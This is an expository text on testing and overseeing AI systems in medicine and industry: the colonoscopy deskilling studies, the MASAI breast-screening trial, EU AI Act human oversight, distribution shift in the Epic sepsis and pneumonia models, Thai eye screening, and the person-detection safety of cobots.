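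Critics offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that total colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. New software often brings other organisational changes, which the study did not measure. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

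Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but interpret it as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it.

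Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that skill loss could also distort randomised trials. If doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working unaided, the AI's benefit will look bigger than it is.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final figure was not significantly different from the first. The share for experienced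 doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout.

The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, it is more a habit of waiting for the software's marks than a loss of ability. But doctors at a hospital that uses AI permanently are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and they will need their unaided skill whenever the software fails or a guard rejects a case.

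### Selective review in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence for combining people with a model comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

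| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload was 44% lower in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, and the reduction was about the same in the complete trial. Reading 10,000 mammograms twice takes 167 hours at 30 seconds a reading, so a 44% reduction would save about 73 hours.

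Cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, were the trial's main safety measure because they include cancers that the readers missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial supports the claim that reading with AI is not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it is better.

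The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

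MASAI's results are consistent with those of the automation-bias experiments. The experiments concentrated wrong advice in dozens of cases, whereas the Swedish radiologists met it at its natural rate. They may well have missed some cancers because they deferred to the software, but its help with others may have more than offset those misses. The trial compared whole arrangements and did not separate these effects.

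Selective review can direct attention only to what the software flags as suspicious. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in MASAI on Norwegian data. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which people had missed or which weren't yet visible. A newer version gave it to 93.5% and 44.5%, respectively. With either version, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader.

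Other programmes are considering having the software replace one of two human readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated this with Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. Reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers detected rose by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients, they found that its thresholds needed adjusting for the new images.

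### Article 14 and how to test a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
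- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It therefore doesn't generally require someone to approve each output, and monitoring or selective review can be enough. For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

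These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). They will apply in August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products, which would normally include an imaging tool sold as a medical device. The amendment didn't change the oversight duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that lawmakers only gave themselves more time.

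*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether human oversight is effective. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the reviewer has received training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a company can pass even if its reviewers catch no errors. In the second, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers count how many errors they detect and correctly override. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result.

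They acknowledge that experiments are expensive, need people trained in psychology, and may produce results that don't carry over from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since the software and staff change. But they warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could pass as compliant. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) found in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* that studies mostly measure users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, so current research offers limited help.

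For a safety case, the experiment is better evidence because the argument needs a number. The wrist example assumed that the radiologist catches nine in ten of the tool's misses. To support this with 95% confidence, the radiologist would have to catch 29 misses out of 29. At the miss rate in the 10,000-scan example, the radiologist would have to read about 27,000 cleared scans to encounter 29 misses, which would take almost 230 hours. Testers will therefore have to plant known misses in the ordinary workload. If they plant too many, the readers will become more alert than usual and the measured catch rate will be too high.

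### Full review, selective review or none

The choice between full and selective review depends on how many of the model's misses are among the scans selected. Suppose a reader checks only the 1,000 cleared scans about which the model was least certain, and these include six of the ten misses. The review takes 8.3 hours, and a reader who doesn't defer to the model finds 4.8 of the six on average. About five patients are still missed, fewer than under a full review by a reader who defers half the time.

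Reading the other 8,415 cleared scans would take another 70 hours and find about three more patients, at a cost of roughly $4,400 each. For a serious disease that is probably worth paying if enough readers are available, but often they aren't. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening programmes are short of radiologists. When readers are scarce, reviewing only the scans the model is uncertain about is a better use of their hours, provided that testers have measured how many of the model's misses its uncertainty flags. If the model assigns high confidence to its errors, as classifiers often do, most of the ten misses will be among the scans that nobody reads.

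Removing the reviewer altogether is justified if the model meets the safety target alone. That is a much stronger claim, and testing it for the wrist tool required 2,995 fractures instead of 299. A person still has to take the cases that the guards reject, and there should be time to correct a miss later. Repeated screening gives another chance to catch a missed case, but an emergency department may not. A few eye-screening tools are already authorised to work without a reader under similar conditions.

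A model working alone should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. In the example, the model alone misses ten patients and a single reader misses twenty, so a clinic with one reader and no model would miss fewer if it switched to the model. A clinic that already uses both, and lets either flag a case, would miss more if it dropped the reader. MASAI can't show how software alone would compare with existing care in breast screening, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, a simulation with Australian data, reports that software can match individual radiologists but not the teams of readers that screening programmes use.

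In a cobot cell, a safety case should not count the operator's attention as a safeguard, even if someone is there all day, because the operator can't react quickly enough to prevent a collision.

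## Retesting when the site, the cases or the model change

A test result no longer applies when the cases or the model change. The cases can change when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, a factory switches suppliers, or doctors start ordering scans for milder complaints. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system receives in use and those its developers trained or tested it on. The developer may also update the model.

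Some shifts are sudden. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine on a Monday, every image from then on lies outside a domain that lists only the old machine, and a guard that reads the machine's name from the image file will stop them all. Slow drift is harder to notice because every single case can stay within the limits. A system's overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of cases of kind $k$ and $f_k$ is the failure rate on that kind. Suppose a fracture tool misses 1% of ordinary fractures and 10% of hairline fractures. If hairline fractures make up a tenth of the total, it misses 1.9% overall. If their share grows to three tenths, it misses 3.7%, although neither the tool nor the list of permitted cases has changed.

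Performance can also differ between groups of patients at one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a model for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on its original patients and 0.67 on a second set, whose collection ended almost a year later. The two collection periods overlap, so the drop may not be due to time alone.

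### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

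The pooled AUC of 0.931 was itself misleading. Measured separately, the same network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled figure was higher than both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. The networks could have done something similar, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sites.

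To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which they chose each hospital's pneumonia rate. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose on the pooled test set but not in Indiana.

The limits did not include the site or how common pneumonia is there. No clinic reads a random mixture of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, so the pooled test set didn't represent any place where the network might be used. The jointly trained network also had a higher AUC in Indiana than the two networks trained on one hospital each, so training on several hospitals was not itself a mistake. That result is imprecise, though, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

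Drops of this size are still common. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, cites a systematic review of radiology models in which the AUC commonly fell by 0.05 to 0.15 on outside data. Vallée warns against blaming irrelevant cues for every drop, because hospitals also differ in their mix of patients and in how they label images. Labelling may have contributed to the drop in Indiana, where people labelled the X-rays by hand, while software labelled most of the others.

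### A sepsis model with the wrong target

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The developer, Epic Systems, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

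The model could therefore do well by flagging patients doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan researchers excluded scores the model gave after a clinician had intervened. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom a warning matters most. The task was the wrong limit here, because hospitals wanted warnings of sepsis that staff had not yet recognised, but Epic had developed the model to predict when staff would recognise it.

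Hospitals also could not assume that the model would perform equally well everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests of the original model in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To find 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have found fewer than 60%. All four sites had tuned the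 model before using it, so the study did not test the version a fifth hospital would run.

A stated limit of the new version is that its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could give a valid score. If these count as misses, the model found about 42% of the cases there instead of 60%. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

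### Eye screening in eleven Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), and patients could wait ten weeks for a result that the system could give in ten minutes. But rejected images were a bigger problem than accuracy. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of which nurses had taken in poor light.

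Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They describe a conflict between the system's threshold for image quality and the conditions in which clinics had to work. The software enforced the threshold, but there was no requirement for surroundings, such as a darkened room, that would have allowed clinics to meet it.

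The procedure for rejected images was also poor because patients had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing images, and NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the possible travel and expense. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) writes that the team changed the procedure during the study so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images with the patient's records.

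In the accompanying trial at nine Thai sites, the system found 91.4% of vision-threatening cases among 7,651 patients, while specialists who read the same images found 84.8% (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*).

Image quality has remained a problem. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, found that the system could not grade 20.9% of photographs at 45 Indian sites, compared with 13.1% for human graders. The system rejected about a third of the photographs of patients over 60. In an American comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics with a trained photographer. The patients may also have differed, but training the staff who take the photographs could well help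 more than improving the model.

### Testing at the site before use

An acceptance test is a trial of the system on a site's own cases before anyone relies on it. The hospital runs the system in the background, hides its outputs from the staff treating the patients, and compares those outputs with a reference standard. If the hospital adjusts the alert threshold, it should choose the new threshold using one sample and measure the result on another.

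*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) shows how much such a test can matter. The researchers tested several eye-screening products in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. The product that was best on most other measures found only 68.3% of cases, below the 85% benchmark that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used for an earlier product. A hospital should choose its pass mark before it sees test results, because afterwards it can nearly always find a measure on which its preferred product ranks first.

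A local test can be smaller than the developer's if other sites have already produced good evidence, because the hospital mainly has to find out whether the tool does much worse on its own patients. Suppose a fracture tool found 95% of fractures elsewhere, and the hospital would reject it if it found only 85% of its own. If the hospital tests the tool on 68 local fractures and allows at most five misses, a tool that finds 85% has less than a 5% chance of passing, and one that finds 95% has an 88% chance.

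The required sample depends on the drop in performance that the test has to detect, not on the size of the hospital. The invented emergency department from earlier examples, with 459 fractures a year within the tool's domain, would see the required 68 in under two months. A hospital a tenth of that size would need a year and a half. If a quarter of the wrists are fractured, either hospital needs about 272 X-rays. Three expert readings of each, at the earlier price of $69 per X-ray, would cost about $19,000. Spread over the first year's examinations, that is about $10 each at the larger hospital and $100 at the smaller one.

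A small hospital could test the tool on only 20 fractures and allow no misses. Passing would rule out a sensitivity below 86% with 95% confidence, but a tool that finds 95% of fractures would fail almost two-thirds of the time. The hospital could instead use X-rays from its archive, if the equipment and patients haven't changed much. It could also pool cases with neighbouring hospitals, but then a tool that finds 95% of fractures at four hospitals and 70% at the fifth would appear to find 90% everywhere.

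Factories usually collect cases faster and often know at once whether a robot gripped a part correctly. But a small-batch workshop that changes products after every 200 parts will never reach the 299 trials without a failure needed to show a failure rate below one in 100 for any one product. It has to either define the domain so that one test covers a whole family of parts, or make failures harmless enough that a weaker claim is enough.

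### How many hospitals test

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites 2023 survey data showing that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models evaluated their accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that had built their own tools were more likely to test. Hospitals that buy finished products need local testing at least as much as those that build their own, because they know less about how the developer trained the model.

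The figures improved in 2024, when 71% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% said so for bias. These figures are self-reported, and an "evaluation" could have covered anywhere from 20 cases to 20,000.

The number of systems to test is also growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025 and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Hospitals with at least one use reported about nine on average. Some uses, such as scheduling, carry little physical danger, but a small hospital may still need several acceptance tests at once.

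### Monitoring when the right answers come late

An acceptance test can't detect later drift, and in daily use the right answers often become known late or never. For example, a patient with a missed fracture may go to another hospital weeks later. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out that a model's performance can decline while ordinary computer measurements, such as memory use, stay normal.

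Operators can at least track the tool's inputs and outputs, such as patients' ages, the share of images rejected and the share flagged. If a fracture tool flags 25% of wrists one month and 15% the next, something has changed. The cause may only be fewer falls once the icy weather ends, so such a change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

Radiologists' reports are a faster substitute for the right answer. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares the outputs of AI tools with these reports and lets hospitals compare their results with those of other sites. This takes little extra expert time and should reveal large problems, such as a tool that stops working properly after a scanner upgrade.

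Smaller problems can go unnoticed among ordinary disagreements between the model and readers. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the model misses 10 of 100 diseased patients, a reader misses 20, and each wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 9.7% of scans. If the model's misses double to 20, the disagreement rate rises by only 0.06 percentage points. If readers defer to the model, even less of the change would show. A hospital would learn more by counting the cases in which the tool found nothing and a later scan or operation confirmed disease.

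A system can also influence the records used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A sepsis alert may prompt these orders, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small in their study.

Expert review of a random sample avoids both problems, as long as the experts don't see the system's output. Brant and colleagues drew about 400 images a quarter across all uses of Google's system, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. On the Indian images, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% for severe disease. However, the sample contained only 146 severe cases from 45 sites over four and a half years, or about three per site, which was too few to show that the system was failing at one clinic. Brant and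 colleagues also left out images on which the graders could not agree.

Brant and colleagues call the process costly but give no figure. If each grading took two minutes, having three graders each grade 400 images would take 40 hours a quarter. At $200 an hour, that is $32,000 a year. A company that spreads the cost over hundreds of thousands of patients could afford this, but a single rural clinic could not.

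### Limits that trigger withdrawal

Operators should decide before deployment which results will make them suspend the system, because poor results are easy to explain away afterwards. After a sudden change, such as a new scanner, they can simply keep the system off until it passes a new acceptance test.

A rule for detecting slow drift has to balance false alarms against delay. At the rates in the Indian study, a quarterly sample of 400 images contains about 13 gradable cases of severe disease. Suppose the operator suspends the system after two or more misses in a quarter. If sensitivity is still 97%, this happens by chance in about 6% of quarters, so roughly one year in five has at least one false alarm. If sensitivity has fallen to 85%, the rule has a 60% chance of detecting the fall in any one quarter. Waiting for a year's 52 cases and allowing three misses would detect the same fall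 96% of the time and reduce false alarms to one year in 14, but a faulty system could stay in use for a year. A sensible compromise is to test a larger sample after a quarterly alarm and suspend the system if that confirms the problem.

Suspending the system also requires that staff can work without it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently and compare them, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care.

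### Updates under a change control plan

Developers often respond to drift by retraining the model, but Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve performance may make it worse. Regulators must therefore choose between reviewing every update, which delays repairs, and letting developers change an authorised device on their own.

The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A developer lists the intended changes, describes how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The developer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a plan for the wrist tool could allow the developer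 to add a third X-ray machine once the tool has passed a test on 299 new fractures from that machine. A version that also looked for bone tumours would fall outside the plan.

The FDA doesn't check the result before each release, so the test in the plan is very important. If a developer tries ten bad updates, each with a 5% chance of passing its own fresh test, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The plan should limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one. Developers can program their release software to block any update that fails. Nirujan and colleagues describe such gates in a review of 44 studies, but found that few studies had evaluated them in realistic operation.

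A change control plan covers the developer's test but not the hospital's, so hospitals need to know when an update is coming. A hospital that has kept its 272 X-rays and their correct answers can run the new version on them in minutes and look at every case where the output has changed, rather than repeat the whole acceptance test with new cases for each update. This takes almost no expert time, and it works for small hospitals too. But the developer must never get the images, and the hospital still has to add recent cases regularly, or it will test each new model on patients and equipment from years ago.

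## Cobots on the assembly line

Engineers can make a cobot cell safe without relying on any of its learned components. They can limit how hard the robot presses or hits, or they can make it stop before anyone can reach it. A conventional controller enforces these safeguards, so they work even when the vision system makes a mistake.

### Limits on contact

With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only gently. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 gives engineers data for setting force limits low enough to avoid pain or discomfort, according to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*.

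The specification's definitions, reproduced by Certifico, distinguish transient contact, in which the person's body part is free to recoil from the robot, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp it against something else in the cell, such as a table. Clamping is more dangerous because the person can't move away. Engineers can sometimes prevent it by moving the table out of the arm's reach.

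A simple model of a free collision treats the body part as a spring. The peak force is then

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the robot and the person meet, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part and $\mu$ is the effective mass of the arm and body part together. Suppose the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre and the effective mass is 8 kg. At 1 m/s the peak force is about 447 newtons, and at 0.25 m/s it is about 112. This is why cells that allow contact usually run slowly.

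The model ignores padding, sharp edges and the shape of the gripper, so engineers also drive the arm into a measuring instrument. Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012), in *Collaborative Robotics*, presented early tests of a device that measures the forces in such collisions. Engineers should test with the gripper and parts that the cobot will carry, because a force that is harmless from a rounded surface can cut someone when it comes from the edge of a metal sheet. If a learned planner chooses the arm's path, they also have to measure at the worst points the arm is allowed to reach, because it may not follow a fixed route.

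### The protective distance

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot can move faster, but it has to stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the distance this takes. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C + Z_h + Z_r$$

The person walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$ during the system's reaction time $T_r$ and the robot's stopping time $T_s$. The robot keeps moving at speed $v_r$ during the reaction time and then travels the braking distance $B$. The remaining terms are margins. $C$ is how far someone can reach into the sensor's field before it responds, and $Z_h$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the person's and the robot's positions.

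Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops 0.3 seconds later after travelling another 0.15 metres, and the margins add up to 0.3 metres. The distance is

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 \text{ m}$$

More than half of this distance comes from the person walking. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, so a slow sensor requires a lot of floor space.

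Engineers can check the result with a black-box test. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) describes a protocol in which testers measure the distance left between the robot and an obstacle after a full stop, and compare it with a target from the risk assessment. They report the target for every test because it can vary with the size of the obstacle, the robot and the sensors.

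The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the requirements for collaborative use that were previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete cell, including ways to safeguard it. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and includes a method for measuring the maximum force of Class I robots.

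These documents offer much less help when the sensor that detects people contains machine learning. In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) complained that the robot standards of the time did not specifically address learned components. They proposed searching for dangerous conditions in simulation. In their example, an arm sorts objects on a conveyor belt while a neural network detects the objects and the operator's hands. A search algorithm varies the conditions in the cell to find simulations in which the person comes too close to the arm. The simulations showed that raising the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s could cause this. An engineer can then lock the belt at a tested speed, which is probably easier than improving the network.

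### A learned person detector at Fraunhofer IKS

Cages, light barriers and slow speeds protect workers but limit production, so some engineers want to replace these safeguards with cameras that use learned person detection. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first round of development at Fraunhofer IKS. In its use case, trained workers and automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which carry goods, share a hall with fixed robot arms. The arm has to stop when a person enters its area but keep working when an AGV does. A light barrier usually can't tell the two apart.

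The researchers based their operating domain on PAS 1883, the vocabulary for automated vehicles. The environment includes light, temperature and airborne particles. The moving elements are people, vehicles and the things people carry. The scenery covers the hall's layout, the background and anything that could hide someone or cast a shadow. Each entry has limits and assumptions. For example, people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, move their arms and legs at up to 2 m/s and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². A running worker is therefore outside the domain, and only workplace rules can prevent running.

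Kurzidem and colleagues treat the definition of the operating domain as provisional, because a condition that seemed irrelevant at first, or that nobody knew about, may turn out to affect safety. If the detector proves sensitive to such a condition, they add it to the definition. They also point out that industrial automation, unlike automated driving, has no standard description of an operating domain yet.

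A laboratory version of the hall has a robot arm in the middle and three cameras on the ceiling. The cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one may be visible to the others. The software combines learned object detection with a conventional program that detects motion.

For the whole system to be safe, a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. From this the researchers derived a requirement that the detector's miss rate be "sufficiently low", which they defined as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. This corresponds to performance level b in ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems.

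Their test set contained 2,520 frames in which they had marked 7,532 people. The detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25.2%. Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that this does not meet the requirement, but point out that the system can combine several frames. If the detector misses a person in one frame with probability 0.2518, and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses the person in nine frames in a row is

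$$0.2518^9 \approx 0.000004$$

This is below one in 100,000. Eight frames would not be enough.

### Whether nine frames are enough

The calculation requires the misses to be independent, like rolls of a die. Kurzidem and colleagues state this condition, but their own examples show that it doesn't hold. The detector had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with one mostly hidden behind a box.

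Most training images for person detectors show people standing or walking, so a detector may miss someone crouching to tie a shoe. If the cameras take ten frames a second, nine frames take less than a second, and the person will probably be crouching in all of them. A detector that misses them in the first frame because of their posture will probably miss them in the next eight as well.

If workers spend 1% of their time in poses that the detector never recognises, the chance of missing a person in all nine frames is at least 1%, however well the detector does the rest of the time. That is a thousand times the researchers' target. In the worst case, the detector could miss the same quarter of people in every frame and always detect everyone else, so combining frames would not reduce its 25% miss rate at all.

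Testers could measure the nine-frame miss rate directly from video. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 independent nine-frame sequences showing a person, and the detector would have to detect the person in at least one frame of every sequence.

The 25% figure also comes from a targeted test set. The researchers looked for scenes in which person detectors struggle, including some with people who were completely covered. Neither the 25% nor its ninth power is therefore a failure rate for a real factory hall, where the detector would probably do better in ordinary work.

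Another problem is that the target is a rate per hour, whereas the calculation gives a probability per nine frames. At ten frames a second, the system processes 4,000 groups of nine frames an hour. Suppose someone stays in the area the whole time and the arm restarts whenever the system detects nobody in a group. Even if the misses were independent, the arm would wrongly restart about once every 61 hours. That is about 1,600 times the permitted rate, although not every wrong restart would injure someone. Under the same assumptions, the system would have to combine 15 frames to meet the target.

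Waiting for more frames also requires more floor space. Nine frames take 0.9 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving towards them at 1 m/s can close a gap of 2.34 metres. This could increase the protective distance in the earlier example from 1.19 to 3.53 metres. A circle with the larger radius covers almost nine times as much floor.

The system could stop the arm as soon as any frame shows a person, which would usually take less time, but the distance must still cover people whom the detector finds only in the ninth frame, because the calculation includes them. Cameras with 30 frames a second would reduce the extra distance to 0.78 metres, but their frames would be even more alike, so the misses would be less independent.

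Stopping the arm when the detector reports a person in any one of nine frames also increases false alarms. If the detector wrongly reported a person in 1% of empty frames, and these errors were independent, 8.6% of the nine-frame groups would contain a false alarm, or over 300 groups an hour. Kurzidem and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear whether the arm could work productively under this rule.

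Their other measures would help with some of the misses. A second camera may see a person whom a box hides from the first, but extra cameras may not help with a crouching person, who is crouching in all three images. The motion detector may catch that person if they move. It may also react to a passing AGV, and if the arm then stops, the factory loses the main advantage of learned detection. For unusual clothing, such as fire protection suits, the researchers suggest more varied training images. They planned to examine these remedies in another round of development, so the 25% is weak evidence of how good these detectors can become.

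Operators could also watch for long runs of misses once a detector is in use. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) suggests an indicator that reports a problem with the safety argument after, for example, five missed detections in a row. At ten frames a second, a detector with independent misses at a rate of 25% would trigger this about 27 times for every hour that a person is in view, and one with a rate of 1% about once in 32 years of such time. With a good detector, a run of five misses would therefore be strong evidence of a systematic fault, such as a failure to recognise an unfamiliar pose. But identifying misses requires a second sensor or a person who reviews the recordings.

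### An inspection cobot in a Turkish factory

Most cobots with learned vision today avoid this problem because their safety doesn't depend on recognising people. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha et al., 2026) describes one such cobot at Silverline, a kitchen appliance maker in Turkey. The cobot moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of cooker hoods, and a learned detector marks possible defects. A second learned model tracks the hoods on the conveyor and starts an inspection when one has been still in front of the arm for more than three seconds.

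If the tracking model makes a mistake, the arm could start at the wrong moment. The cell therefore limits the arm's speed according to ISO/TS 15066 and has separate marked zones for people and robots, and operators must complete safety training. Software checks planned movements for collisions, and a conventional industrial controller can stop all motion in an emergency. The system also flags low-confidence predictions before they can become robot commands. This check is useful, but the cell's safety should not depend on it, because a learned model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

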